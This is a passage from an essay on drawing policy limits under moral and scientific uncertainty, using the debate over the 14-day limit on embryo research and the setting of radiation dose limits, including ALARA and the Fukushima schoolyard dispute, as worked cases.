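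Under bargaining, however, tossing a coin between the ban and the 100-day limit beats the middle limit, because it is worth 0.5 on average to each side, which gives a product of 0.5. Few regulators would settle embryo policy by coin toss. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find the same odd result in a case about dividing a charity budget, and tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness.

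The result also depends heavily on what happens without a deal. The formula considers only options that leave neither side worse off than no deal would. If the law already bans research or sets a 100-day limit, that rule stays, because its supporters would lose from any change. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss several ways of choosing this no-deal outcome but find none that is clearly right.

Which questions the official takes together also matters. Delegates can give way on a question they care little about in return for one they care about more, but only if both are up for decision. Newberry and Ord accept that separate decisions can produce a set of outcomes that every delegate thinks is worse than another set. Negotiating every decision together would avoid this but would be hopelessly complicated.

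### Agreement without shared reasons

None of these methods settles a dispute between citizens, because citizens differ in how confident they are in each moral view. Someone who is certain that embryo research kills a person will not be satisfied to hear that an official gave that belief a weight of 10 per cent.

Citizens can compromise on a limit that each side thinks is wrong but prefers to the alternative. Splitting the difference is simple, but it encourages each side to exaggerate its demands. If one side wants to ban research and the other wants to allow it for up to 28 days, the midpoint is 14 days. The second side could have raised the midpoint to 30 days by asking for 60.

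In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) describes a less demanding kind of agreement, in which people agree on a result and on fairly narrow reasons for it, but not on any fundamental principle. When they get stuck on an abstraction, they move to something more specific. Suppose a town bans fishing on its river from mid-March to mid-June. An angler supports the ban because fish spawn then, an animal-welfare campaigner because fewer fish suffer, and a birdwatcher because the banks are quiet during nesting. They can agree on the ban without settling whether fish have rights.

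John Rawls's overlapping consensus is a related idea. The Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) gives the example of Catholics and secular humanists who support the same basic constitutional principles, each for their own reasons. Sunstein's agreements can be much more specific. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) distinguishes agreements on abstract phrases, such as freedom of speech, from agreements on particular practices. People who agree on the phrase that embryos deserve "respect" may still want limits anywhere from zero days to several months, whereas a 14-day limit is a particular practice that an inspector can check.

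This helps explain why bright lines can survive deep disagreement, but it doesn't determine which number to choose. The fishing ban works because spawning and nesting happen to fall in the same months. If they didn't, the angler and the birdwatcher would want different dates and have to bargain. Such agreement can also leave out other people, such as townspeople who want to fish in May and may have good reasons to.

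Public justification sets a stricter test, under which the state may enforce a law only if it can justify that law to all reasonable people. Barrett and Schmidt argue that moral uncertainty supports this principle as weighty but not absolute, because high moral stakes can override it. In the embryo dispute, people also disagree about the stakes. An official who thinks there is a substantial chance that embryo research kills people has some reason to impose a stricter limit than many reasonable citizens would accept.

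### Wrongs that people will not trade

Some people object to seeking a middle point at all. Suppose half of a legislature wants to let police torture suspects for up to an hour and the other half wants to ban torture. Those who want a ban would say that a thirty-minute compromise authorises a grave wrong, makes them party to it, and trades away the interests of victims who had no part in the negotiation. Someone who believes an embryo is a person can say the same about any limit above zero.

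One way to express an absolute prohibition in numbers is to rank avoiding the wrong above everything else, however unlikely the wrong is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that no government could apply such a rule to all risks of harming the innocent, because any criminal justice system will sometimes imprison innocent people. A milder way is to cap the total value of saving lives at, say, 100 units and count killing an innocent person as a loss of 1,000. Then no number of lives saved could justify an act certain to kill an innocent person, but a large enough number could justify an act with a risk of just under 10 per cent. Our official, whose credence is 10.2 per cent on day 1, would have to forbid research altogether.

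But this only helps people who are unsure. For someone certain that embryos are persons, the research is certainly killing, and assigning numbers only restates the refusal to trade. A better reply is that a person can accept a limit without agreeing that the research it permits is acceptable. A legislator who thinks all embryo research is wrong can vote for 14 days over 28 because it prevents some of the wrong, and can say so while continuing to campaign for a ban. This reply is weaker when a ban could pass, because voting for the limit may prevent it. It also doesn't work for anyone who thinks that helping to draft rules for a killing is wrong even when the rules save lives.

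When people disagree about what is wrong, a government that wants them to obey a limit can ask them to accept the procedure for choosing it and leave them free to oppose the limit itself. It should not ask them to endorse the limit.

### What would justify moving the limit

Expected choiceworthiness gives the official an exact limit and a rule for changing it. If the benefit of an experiment rose from 200 units to 300, her limit would stay at day 14, but at 460 units it would move to day 30. The limit would also move, to day 25, if the benefit stayed at 200 and she shifted 25 points of credence from the primitive-streak view to the view about minds.

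However, the number is exact only given her credences, which nobody can audit, and a colleague with different credences will calculate a different limit. A government that consulted several careful officials would get a range of limits, which might shift with each new appointment. My Favourite Theory is even less stable, because a small change of opinion can make a different theory the favourite and move the limit by months.

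Bargaining also leaves a range of possible limits until somebody decides how each side values each option and what happens if talks fail. Once a limit is law, it becomes the natural starting point for the next negotiation, and anyone who would lose from a change has a strong bargaining position. Newberry and Ord leave open when the moral parliament should repeal an earlier decision. A compromise between real parties that rested only on their relative strength lacks this protection against change, since a side that wins more seats can ask for a new midpoint.

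An incompletely theorised agreement is stable as long as the different reasons support the same limit. Suppose warmer water makes the town's fish spawn in February. The angler now wants the ban to start earlier. The birdwatcher wants to keep the old dates because the birds still nest in spring. The campaigner would accept an earlier start but would oppose ending the ban sooner. They never agreed on what the ban was for, so they can't use their agreement to decide whether or how to change the dates.

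## Using a visible landmark: the 14-day limit on embryo research

The angler, the birdwatcher and the campaigner could all accept a fishing ban without agreeing on its purpose, but they then had no way to agree on new dates. The 14-day limit on embryo research has a similar history. People with very different views of embryos have tolerated it in British law since 1990, and they are now arguing about whether to extend it to 28 days.

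### How three committees reached the same number

The question arose in 1978 with the birth of Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Because IVF joins egg and sperm outside the body, laboratories now had living human embryos outside the womb. A year later the Ethics Advisory Board, which advised the US health department, suggested that researchers could ethically study such embryos for up to 14 days. The board had held hearings in 11 cities, heard 179 people and received more than 2,000 letters and postcards, according to CASW's *When science outpaces bioethics, public engagement can help*.

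Warnock's committee recommended the same limit in Britain in 1984, and a second American committee did so in 1994. Neither American recommendation led to a federal law, but Parliament enacted the British one in 1990.

The committees chose 14 days for different reasons, as Greely recounts in *The 14-Day Embryo Rule* (2022). The 1979 board was influenced by the idea that an embryo has usually finished implanting in the womb by two weeks, while the two later committees cited the primitive streak. Implantation ends and the streak appears at about the same time, so people who cared about different events could agree on the same limit.

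### What happens around day 14

A week after fertilisation, the embryo is a rough sphere of just over a hundred cells, barely visible to the naked eye. Most of those cells will form the placenta and other supporting tissue, and only a small inner cluster will form the body. The primitive streak appears about a week later and marks the start of gastrulation, in which cells move into place and begin to form the different tissues and organs. Gastrulation takes about a week, according to the review *Human stem cell-based embryo models*.

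Before the primitive streak forms, an embryo can split into identical twins, and two embryos can fuse into one. Some people conclude that until then there is no definite individual who could have a right to life. The timing is not quite settled. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* (Matthews, Iltis and colleagues, 2021) reports that twinning does not seem to occur after 14 days, but MercatorNet's *Why we should not extend the 14-day rule for embryo experimentation* puts the limit as late as day 21 in very rare cases.

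The conclusion can also be challenged on logical grounds. A flatworm cut in two can grow into two complete worms, but it was still one worm before the cut. *Zygotes are Persisting Organisms* defends the view that a human being's individuality begins before day 14. If that view is right, a major argument for the limit fails.

The other common argument is that a 14-day embryo has no nervous system and so cannot feel anything. This is true, but it would support a much later limit. According to Greely, the first neurons with working connections appear late in the fifth week, and a fetus probably cannot feel pain until about week 27.

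### The alternatives the committee weighed

In *Moral Thinking and Government Policy*, Warnock (1985) described how her committee reached its decision. Nobody on it wanted unregulated research, so the choice was between controlled research and none. Robert Edwards, a pioneer of IVF, argued on simple utilitarian grounds that research should go ahead because it would help many people and the embryos would feel no pain.

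The committee accepted the first half of this but rejected the second as a test. Warnock wrote that destroying an embryo harms it, if anything does, whether or not it feels pain. If pain were all that mattered, a scientist could keep embryos alive for weeks under anaesthetic, which she thought no one would tolerate. The majority therefore had to decide whether there was a stage at which an embryo's destruction did not matter morally. They chose the earliest days, when it consists of a few cells and any future baby is a remote prospect. Warnock called this judgement "not utilitarian at all, but intuitive".

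The committee also set the limit in days instead of relying only on the embryo's stage of development. A limit based only on stage would have followed the committee's reasoning more closely, but a scientist accused of keeping an embryo too long could have replied that this one was developing slowly, and each case would have needed an expert investigation. "But everyone can count up to 14," Warnock (2017) wrote, and everyone can keep records for an inspector to examine.

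### What the Act counts

Parliament used both the landmark and the day count. Section 3 of the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* rules out research "after the appearance of the primitive streak", which "is to be taken to have appeared" by the end of 14 days, counting the day the gametes are mixed but not time in storage. The usual paraphrase is "the primitive streak or 14 days, whichever comes first", although those words are not in the Act.

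Suppose a laboratory creates an embryo on 1 March and never freezes it. Research must stop by the end of 14 March. If the primitive streak appears on 13 March, research must stop then, though proving that the streak had appeared would take the kind of expert evidence that Warnock hoped to avoid. If no streak has appeared by the end of 14 March, the law treats it as present, even if the laboratory can show otherwise.

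The landmark gives people a reason to stop at around that point, and an inspector can check the number of days. Warnock accepted that the charge of arbitrariness was "partly justified", since a slightly different number would have served. She also thought the limit meant giving up some knowledge, because scientists had persuaded her that even two or three more days would reveal a surprising amount about early development.

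### A moral boundary or a compromise

People still disagree about what the 14-day limit was supposed to mean. The Hastings Center's *Call to Revisit a Line in the Sand Limiting Human Embryo Research* describes a historical analysis of the policy that concluded nobody intended day 14 to mark the onset of moral status. On this reading, the limit was meant to allow some research while accommodating people with different views about embryos. Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025) also says the committee did not think an embryo suddenly acquired moral status on that day.

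Warnock's 1985 account is harder to reconcile with this. She wrote that, up to 14 days, "the embryo did not count" and its destruction "was not morally significant". She added that researchers should still have to show that they needed human embryos, because these were in some way special. The two accounts are compatible if we separate what the committee permitted from what it forbade. The committee had to make a moral judgement about very early embryos to permit research before day 14, but it could forbid later research out of caution, or out of respect for other people's views, without claiming to know that anything changed on that day.

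Whether day 14 is a moral boundary or a compromise affects what could justify a later limit. Better laboratory technique would be no reason to cross a moral boundary. If the limit is a compromise, it can be renegotiated when circumstances change, but the people who made concessions the first time can reasonably expect a say.

It is hard to find a moral theory that leads to exactly 14 days. *When to create embryos or organoids for research* argues that if moral status comes from being human or from the potential to become a person, creating embryos for research is wrong at any stage. If it comes from present capacities, such as the ability to feel, a 14-day limit is far too strict. Gradualists, who think moral status grows as the embryo develops, can support an early limit, but their view does not specify a day. Some religious traditions have landmarks at other times. According to the Nuffield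 Council on Bioethics, day 40 is important in Judaism because the soul is believed to be first present then, and full moral status comes at birth. All current proposals for a longer limit stop short of day 40.

### The case against any such research

Many opponents of embryo research think the number of days is irrelevant because an embryo is already a human being at an early stage of life. They believe it is wrong to kill a human being at any stage to benefit others, however great the benefit. *Zygotes are Persisting Organisms* accepts that, if its account is right, research that destroys embryos kills human beings, and so do the many IVF treatments in which clinics discard them. One prominent Christian position holds that life needs the utmost care from conception because the embryo is a living thing under the care of God.

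These opponents took part in the debate from the start. Hansard (1984), the official record of Parliament, includes a petition from 258 people in and around Margate, presented a few months after Warnock reported. The petitioners welcomed the report's statement that the embryo's status was "a matter of fundamental principle" which the law should recognise. Another petition presented that day made an exception only for what was done solely for the embryo's benefit.

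Several members of Warnock's committee also refused to support the research, although they wanted a regulator. They argued that an embryo is potentially a person and that the law should protect it as it protects actual persons. Warnock replied that one might as well call an egg a potential person, given the right conditions, and that it was not obvious to her that there is always a duty to supply those conditions. Defenders of the argument answered that researchers deliberately create these embryos and then destroy them. They could add that an embryo, unlike an egg, is already a developing organism. Warnock thought the two sides had reached "a point of no reconciliation".

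For someone who holds this view, moving the limit from 14 days to 28 makes a bad law worse. MercatorNet's article says that if embryos are valuable human beings, the rule should be scrapped and the research stopped. Calum MacKellar of the Scottish Council on Human Bioethics, quoted in Biopolitical Times, made a different objection in 2016. He thought the existing limit had no rational basis, but complained that an extension would "prohibit what is useless and legalise what becomes useful". This objection should trouble supporters of the research too, because it raises the question of whether they would accept any limit that blocked useful research.

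### When the limit began to matter

For its first 25 years, the limit stopped almost nobody. According to Warnock, no one before 2016 had kept a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than nine days, and most survived for three to five. Greely points out that it was easy to promise to keep the limit when no one could break it.

In 2016, teams at the University of Cambridge and Rockefeller University reported growing embryos for about 13 days, then destroying them because of the 14-day limit. Scientists soon began to ask for more time.

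Warnock thought researchers should first make full use of the days they had just gained. She admitted that her reasons were political. In 1990, opponents had predicted that any limit would soon stop having any effect. The limit had held, but they could now say this was only because no one had been able to break it. Raising it as soon as it started to matter would seem to prove them right. She argued that only "a fixed and invariable obstacle" can block a slippery slope. She also feared that a new debate would put everything achieved since 1990 at risk.

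In May 2021, by contrast, the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved growing embryos past 14 days out of the forbidden category in its guidelines, which are not law but which many scientists follow. Researchers may now do such work under substantial oversight, provided that national law allows it and the public broadly supports it. The society did not propose a new limit.

Greely, who rarely opposes an expansion of biological research, called this a serious mistake. If a country dropped the 14-day rule, the guidelines would not prevent an experiment from running to 12 weeks, or 20. He suspected that the society had been unable to agree on another number. A long-standing member of the society, writing on a stem-cell blog, also thought it unnecessarily risky to leave the question open (*Weekly reads*, 2025).

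### The search for a later landmark

In 2016 Greely could see no acceptable line after day 14. In his 2022 article he considers ten candidates, and the table below lists some of them with his objections. The times are counted from fertilisation, and several are uncertain.

| Landmark | Approximate time | Greely's objection |
|---|---|---|
| First electrical signs of a heartbeat | Week 3 | The heart is a pump, no more essential to life than the liver |
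| First connected neurons | Late in week 5 | The first cells of an organ matter less than whether it works |
| Change of name from embryo to fetus | End of week 8 | The change of name is arbitrary |
| Survival outside the womb | Week 21 | The date moves with medicine, and by then the fetus looks like a baby |
| Ability to feel pain | Week 27 | This comes after the fetus could survive outside the womb |

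Greely could defend a limit at the point of survival outside the womb, but he would feel uneasy about the research well before then. He worries that this unease is only an emotional reaction to something that looks like a baby, and he can't say at what stage of development it begins.

Greely therefore proposed an interim limit of 35 days, based on when researchers need embryos rather than on the embryo itself. Researchers can watch embryos develop in the laboratory for the first two weeks, and from about the fourth or fifth week they can study tissue from miscarriages and abortions. They have very little from the period in between, because few women yet know that they are pregnant. By day 35, many women are three weeks late for a period and suspect or know that they are pregnant. Under Greely's proposal, a legislature or national body would first have to decide that the research was worth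 allowing in general, and a local committee would then have to approve each project.

This argument supports a particular range without requiring agreement about moral status, but it has some odd consequences. Greely accepts that the limit should come down if women began to detect pregnancies earlier and more tissue became available. Taken strictly, the same reasoning would allow later experiments in a country that banned abortion, because researchers there would have less tissue to study. The argument also wouldn't reassure people who are concerned about the embryo.

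### The case for 28 days

The most common proposal is 28 days. The bioethicist Sophia McCully argued for it in early 2021, partly because many important changes happen in the third and fourth weeks. Cook's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* reports that she also thought the existing law was inconsistent. A woman may lawfully abort a much older embryo, and scientists may study its tissue if she consents, but they may not study a 15-day embryo that no one intended to implant. Greely, who supports abortion rights, thinks the two cases differ because a pregnancy occupies a woman's body and affects her future, and researchers have no comparable interest.

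In *Human embryo research* (*Nature*, 2025), De Los Angeles, Benvenisty and colleagues set out a plan for extending the limit to 28 days. They propose a new landmark, the closure of the neural tube, which later becomes the brain and spinal cord. They note that the basic body plan is largely complete by then, and that donated tissue is much easier to obtain afterwards. Research on embryos between days 14 and 28 might help explain miscarriages, heart defects and spina bifida.

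Official bodies have also recommended a 28-day limit. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which regulates British embryo research, did so in late 2024, according to PET's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. The Health Council of the Netherlands made the same recommendation but would require each project to serve a clear and justifiable interest that no other method could meet, according to PET's *Health Council of the Netherlands recommends doubling the 14-day limit*.

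The new landmark has a weaker claim to moral significance than the old one. Some people think the primitive streak matters morally because of twinning, but that argument doesn't support day 28, which is after even the latest estimated point at which twins can form. Greely doubts that the closure of the neural tube has great moral significance. The extra two weeks might also cross a line that other people do care about. *Weekly reads* finds the proposal's arguments solid overall but expects a heartbeat to become apparent at around day 20 or 21, and some people date the beginning of life from the heartbeat.

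Under any extension of the limit, embryos in a dish might not develop as they would in a pregnancy, because after about a week they have no womb to burrow into and no placenta to supply them. Greely suggests testing this in monkeys by comparing 20-day embryos grown in the laboratory with others taken from the womb. If the two were very different, there would be little reason to grow human embryos for that long.

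### The arguments of 2025 and 2026

Supporters of the existing limit can point to its record. *Bright-Line Policy and the Future of the Fourteen-Day Rule* (2025) calls it a notable success in science policy because it is clear and stable and has fostered public trust, and urges care over any change. This is a good argument for a fixed limit, but less clearly one for 14 days over 28, since a 28-day limit would be just as clear. A change would put at risk the belief that the limit stays where it is. The record is also less impressive than its length suggests, because for most of that time keeping to the limit required no restraint.

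In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommended extending the British limit to 30 days. It had consulted a citizens' summit of 110 people and held discussions with groups that medical research often overlooks. Robin Lovell-Badge of the Francis Crick Institute, who chaired the working group behind the 2021 guidelines and co-wrote the *Nature* proposal, welcomed the recommendation in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*. In the same piece, Norah Fogarty of King's College London said that 30 days would let researchers observe the stages at which conditions linked to miscarriage and stillbirth arise.

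Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics at the University of Oslo, was not persuaded. She said that members of the public were moved by the prospect of medical benefits, but had heard about those benefits from scientists, who stand to gain most from the change. She recalled that scientists had once promised cures for all kinds of diseases from embryonic stem cells, and thought those claims now looked exaggerated. She also wondered whether the 14-day limit had ever been a moral constraint, or only a signal that some things were off limits to scientists.

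Smajdor's criticism affects how much weight the consultation deserves, since people who hear inflated promises may accept a limit they would otherwise reject. The benefits may still be real. Warnock had expected that any change would need an inquiry as elaborate as her own, with many non-scientists and evidence from outside science. The Council's consultation partly met that expectation.

Serious proposals now exist for limits of 28, 30 and 35 days, and all rely largely on the same gap in knowledge, so most of the case for 28 days also supports 35. The 28-day limit is the easiest of the three to defend as a stopping place because it is close to a landmark and has the backing of two national bodies, but these reasons don't show that the limit should move at all.

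### Embryo models

Scientists grow embryo models from stem cells, so the models have no day of fertilisation from which to start counting. Some skip stages such as implantation, some represent only part of an embryo, and they don't necessarily develop at a predictable pace. For these reasons, *Morally relevant features warranting ethical oversight in human stem cell-based embryo models* argues that no single day-based limit can cover them all.

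The amended *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* defines an embryo as "a live human embryo". That was adequate when embryos were easy to recognise, but it does not settle how closely an embryo model must resemble an embryo to count as one. In practice, British regulation does not cover these models, though researchers have had a voluntary code of practice since 2024.

Applying the existing rules to the models would close the gap, but it could also stop research on them. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics says this happened in Australia, which interpreted its law in roughly this way. The Council instead wants the UK Parliament to state that models and embryos are legally distinct, ban implanting a model in a person or an animal for reproduction, and let regulators test lighter forms of oversight.

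*A two-tier framework for responsible research on human embryo models* proposes limits based on development, on the principle that no model should ever become able to feel. Ordinary research would stop when the neural tube closed, or when limb buds and a set number of body segments appeared, which corresponds to about day 28 in an embryo. Researchers could continue to the equivalent of about day 56 under closer oversight. An inspector would need considerable expertise to apply these limits, and a laboratory could dispute whether a model had reached them. Warnock's committee chose to count days because of these difficulties.

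Better embryo models will not end the dispute about research on embryos. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics thinks models are unlikely ever to replace embryos, because scientists have to check findings from a model against real embryos. Models also become more useful as they resemble embryos more closely, but this makes it harder to explain why the law should permit research on one that it forbids on the other.

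### The law at the end of 2026

The limit in the UK is still 14 days. The HFEA and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics can only recommend a change, and Parliament would have to amend the Act. Until it does, a researcher who keeps an embryo longer commits a criminal offence.

South Africa's health minister may permit research on embryos no more than 14 days old, under a provision described in *Heritable human genome editing and the politics of law*. France is preparing to revise its bioethics law, and *Embryo research and stem cells in France* (Willows, 2026) considers what that could mean for embryos and embryo models. The United States never turned its committees' advice into a federal limit. Since 1995, Congress has barred the National Institutes of Health from funding nearly all research that harms embryos, whatever their age. That restriction applies only to public money, so it sets no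 time limit for privately funded laboratories.

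## Setting a limit when no level is known to be safe: radiation doses

Warnock's committee could tie its limit to the primitive streak, which many people already thought important. Regulators can similarly tie a limit to a threshold for some radiation injuries. Radiation burns the skin, for example, only if the dose is large enough to kill enough cells. A regulator can find that threshold by observation and set the limit some way below it. The gap between a limit and the level at which serious harm becomes likely is called a safety margin, and it allows for errors and delays.

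Cancer is different because a larger dose makes it more likely but no more severe, and nobody has found a dose below which the added chance is zero. Regulators therefore have no known threshold below which to set a limit for cancer risk.

### A straight line down to zero

US radiation rules, like those of most countries, assume that the added risk of cancer is proportional to dose all the way down. This is the linear no-threshold model, often shortened to LNT:

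added risk of fatal cancer = 5 per cent per sievert × dose

A sievert is 1,000 mSv, so each millisievert adds about one chance in 20,000 of fatal cancer. Risk rises in proportion to dose, so its graph is a straight line, with no bend or step where a regulator could set a limit. Any limit above zero allows some deaths, but a limit of zero is impossible because rocks, food and cosmic rays give the average person about 2.4 mSv a year.

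The 5 per cent figure comes mainly from data on survivors of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs. Among them, cancer risk rises in proportion to dose down to about 100 mSv. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), in a passage quoted by the NRC, explains that below that level chance variation and small biases increasingly hide any effect. Scientists therefore estimate the risk at lower doses by extending the line from higher doses. They also make the line less steep, because the survivors received their doses almost instantly and cells have more time to repair damage when a dose arrives slowly. The ICRP halves the slope, though the right correction is uncertain.

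The NRC estimates that exposure at the public limit adds 0.35 percentage points to lifetime risk. The formula gives this figure because 1 mSv a year for 70 years is 0.07 sieverts, and 0.07 × 5 = 0.35. The table shows the same calculation for natural background radiation and for workers who receive the maximum dose every year from age 18 to 65.

| Source of dose | Each year | Years | Total | Added risk of fatal cancer |
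|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public limit | 1 mSv | 70 | 70 mSv | 0.35 points |
| Average natural background | 2.4 mSv | 70 | 168 mSv | 0.84 points |
| ICRP worker limit | 20 mSv | 47 | 940 mSv | 4.7 points |
| US worker limit | 50 mSv | 47 | 2,350 mSv | 11.8 points |

The worker figures are a little too high, because adults are less sensitive than children and some workers would die of other causes first. The ICRP's 1990 estimates were 3.6 per cent for a career at 20 mSv a year and 8.6 per cent for a career at 50 mSv a year, the US limit. Even so, a career at the US limit would carry more than eighty times the one-in-1,000 risk that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration regards as significant. Hardly any workers receive close to that total dose, so the limit alone can't explain why nuclear work is reasonably safe.

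### From tolerance doses to tolerable risk

The first limits assumed that a healthy body could tolerate some radiation without harm. In 1925 Arthur Mutscheller, a physicist working in the American X-ray industry, proposed a "tolerance dose" for X-ray operators. Each month, they could receive a hundredth of the dose that reddens skin. In 1934 the ICRP's predecessor recommended a maximum of 0.2 roentgens a day, or roughly 500 mSv a year in modern units.

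Experts became less confident that a harmless dose existed as geneticists found that radiation caused mutations in fruit flies with no apparent threshold, and later as leukaemia appeared among the bomb survivors. The recommended maximum for workers fell to about 150 mSv a year around 1950 and to an average of about 50 mSv a year later in the 1950s. By then experts had largely stopped claiming the limit was safe, but they had not said how much risk it was supposed to allow.

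The ICRP tried to answer this in 1977 by comparing radiation work with other jobs. It reasoned that in industries known for good safety, fewer than one worker in 10,000 died each year from occupational causes. Where the limit was 50 mSv a year, the average radiation worker received about 5 mSv. At the risk then assumed, roughly 1 per cent per sievert, that dose implied about one death a year among 20,000 workers, which compared well with the safe industries. The NRC made a similar comparison when it rewrote its rules in 1991. It says earlier American limits had rested on "implicit judgements" about health effects.

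The comparison shows only that the average radiation worker is about as safe as the average worker elsewhere, but a limit matters most to workers whose doses reach it. A worker who received the full 50 mSv a year ran five times the benchmark risk, even by the 1977 estimates. New data from the bomb survivors then raised the estimated risk per sievert three- or fourfold.

In 1990 the ICRP therefore tried another method. It classed risks as unacceptable, tolerable (unwelcome but reasonable to put up with) or acceptable, and asked which category a whole career at the limit would fall into. It calculated that career-long doses of 10, 20, 30 and 50 mSv a year would eventually kill 1.8, 3.6, 5.3 and 8.6 per cent of workers respectively. It judged 50 too high and settled on 20, averaged over five years. The calculation narrowed the choice but gave no reason to prefer 20 to 18 or 23, so the exact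 figure was a matter of convenience, as it was with the 14-day rule.

The history of the public limit is less straightforward. In 1977 the ICRP judged from other risks in daily life that people would accept an annual risk of death between one in a million and one in 100,000. If the risk of death from radiation is 1 per cent per sievert, the upper figure corresponds to 1 mSv a year. When the risk estimate rose to 5 per cent, the same reasoning would have given 0.2 mSv. The ICRP kept 1 mSv, and in 1990 it added a justification based on natural radiation. Natural sources other than radon deliver about 1 mSv a year, and at least twice that in some high or rocky places. People seldom consider this when deciding where to live, although moving house might add about as much to their annual dose as the 1 mSv limit allows.

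This argument works something like a landmark because it gives people a familiar quantity to compare with the limit. It doesn't show that the added risk is acceptable, because people who move to the mountains choose to go and benefit from living there.

Limits chosen this way can still be hard to change. The United States declined to adopt the ICRP's lower worker limit of 20 mSv. In 2012 NRC staff recommended preparing to lower the US limit, but the commissioners refused. In 2015 the NRC received three petitions to double the worker limit to 100 mSv and raise the public limit to match, on the grounds that low doses are good for people. It rejected them in 2021, finding no compelling evidence of a benefit.

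### As low as reasonably achievable

If every dose carries some risk, staying under the limit isn't enough. An operator who could halve workers' doses by moving a valve ought to move it, even if the doses are already legal. In 1959 the ICRP asked for doses to be kept "as low as practicable", and the wording later became "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. ALARA is a standard that applies to doses already below the bright line. It reduces the total harm from those doses, while the limit protects each individual from a large risk.

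Regulators can define "reasonably" by putting a price on dose. They count collective dose in person-rem. One person receiving 1 rem (10 mSv) counts as one person-rem, as do ten people receiving 0.1 rem each. The NRC values each person-rem avoided at $5,200 in 2014 dollars, which it calculates by multiplying the value it places on preventing a death by the chance that a rem causes one. If the risk of death is 5 per cent per sievert, 10,000 person-rem cause five deaths, so the price implies spending up to about $10.4 million to prevent each death.

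Suppose a plant could install a $100,000 shield that would spare 20 workers 0.2 rem each a year for ten years. The shield would avoid 40 person-rem, worth $208,000, so installing it is reasonable. If it spared them only 0.05 rem each a year, it would avoid 10 person-rem, worth $52,000, and the plant could leave it out. Like the cutoff for closing the bridge, the price is a way to compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it is expected to prevent.

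In this way an operator can use ALARA to decide when to stop reducing doses, which the underlying model alone doesn't determine. But American operators have gone further. According to the NRC, companies vary widely in what they will pay to avoid a person-rem, and their own benchmarks generally "significantly exceed" its figure. An operator that spends too much loses money, but one that spends too little may face an inspector who disagrees about what was reasonable. This fits Schauer's point about allocating power, since the standard gave inspectors discretion and companies paid to avoid being subject to it.

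### The evidence at low doses

A rough calculation shows why science has not settled the matter. Suppose researchers follow two groups of people for life, one of which receives the public dose limit every year. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in cancer deaths from 20 to 20.35 per cent with the usual statistical test, they would need about 206,000 people in each group. For a tenth of that dose, they would need about 20 million in each. The groups would also have to be almost identical in other ways, because a slight difference in smoking could easily affect cancer deaths more than the radiation does.

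The largest body of evidence still comes from the bomb survivors. In 2017, Grant and colleagues reported 22,538 solid cancers (cancers other than those of the blood) among 105,444 survivors. Risk rose with dose even among survivors who had received less than 100 milligrays. (For the gamma rays and X-rays discussed here, a milligray is equivalent to a millisievert.) The shape of the rise was less clear, because it looked like a straight line among women but curved upwards among men, which would make small doses less dangerous than a straight line implies.

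Nuclear workers provide better evidence about small doses spread over many years. The International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS) followed 309,932 workers in France, Britain and the United States, of whom 28,089 had died of solid cancers by its 2023 results. The death rate from these cancers rose by an estimated 52 per cent per gray. The average worker had accumulated only about 20 milligrays, so the typical increase was around 1 per cent. Among workers with less than 100 milligrays, the increase per gray was, if anything, larger, whereas a threshold would have made it smaller. The study had no individual records of smoking, but excluding lung cancer made little difference to the estimate.

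According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026), published results from INWORKS and the American Million Person Study support a linear relationship between radiation dose and risk for some cancers, even at low doses.

Some of the best contrary evidence comes from Kerala in southern India, where the coastal sand is naturally radioactive. Nair and colleagues followed 69,958 residents for an average of ten and a half years and reported in 2009 that cancer was no more common among those with higher doses, some of whom had accumulated several hundred milligrays. But the study recorded only 1,379 cancers, and its margin of error allowed for an increase of up to 46 per cent per gray, not far below the INWORKS estimate. The result makes a steep rise in risk with dose unlikely but does not rule out a modest one.

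Cells repair damaged DNA, and some respond to a small dose by strengthening their defences, so a dose of a few millisieverts might do no harm. NRC staff replied in 2012 that a threshold could exist only if repair were completely effective at low doses or if single tracks of radiation could not cause harm, and they thought this unlikely. A 2020 review cited by the NRC concluded that the threshold, if one exists, is no higher than 10 mSv.

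The evidence makes a high threshold for harm unlikely, but it is much weaker on whether risk remains proportional to dose below 10 mSv. A regulator can reasonably use the linear no-threshold model to set limits without accepting every death it predicts at tiny doses. The ICRP advises against estimating deaths by multiplying trivial doses by huge populations.

### The Fukushima schoolyards

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and fallout settled on school playgrounds. On 19 April the education ministry told schools that children could use the grounds normally where the radiation measured less than 3.8 microsieverts an hour. Officials had worked backwards from 20 mSv a year. They assumed that a child would spend eight hours a day outdoors and sixteen inside a wooden building that let in 40 per cent of the radiation:

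3.8 × (8 + 16 × 0.4) × 365 ≈ 20,000 microsieverts, or 20 mSv

The ministry took the 20 mSv figure from ICRP advice. For people living in an area contaminated by an accident, the ICRP recommends that authorities choose a target between 1 and 20 mSv a year and bring doses down towards 1 mSv over time. The ministry chose the top of the range and said it would keep trying to reduce exposure, but parents saw that the government had allowed children twenty times the normal public limit, and as much as the ICRP's average limit for nuclear workers.

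Toshiso Kosako, a radiation safety expert at the University of Tokyo who was advising the prime minister, resigned in tears on 29 April, saying he could not accept such a figure for infants and primary school pupils. Some towns had already begun scraping contaminated soil off their playgrounds without waiting for the ministry. After parents from Fukushima protested outside its offices in May, the ministry announced that it would aim for 1 mSv a year at school and help pay to remove the soil.

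Under the model, the original limit was not absurd. One year at 20 mSv adds about 0.1 percentage points to the lifetime risk of fatal cancer, or perhaps two or three times that for a child, which is still less than the risk added by a lifetime at the public limit. Closing schools or moving families would have harmed children too. But the ICRP had justified 20 mSv for workers by asking what adults might tolerate in a job they had chosen and were paid for, and that reasoning did not apply to schoolchildren.

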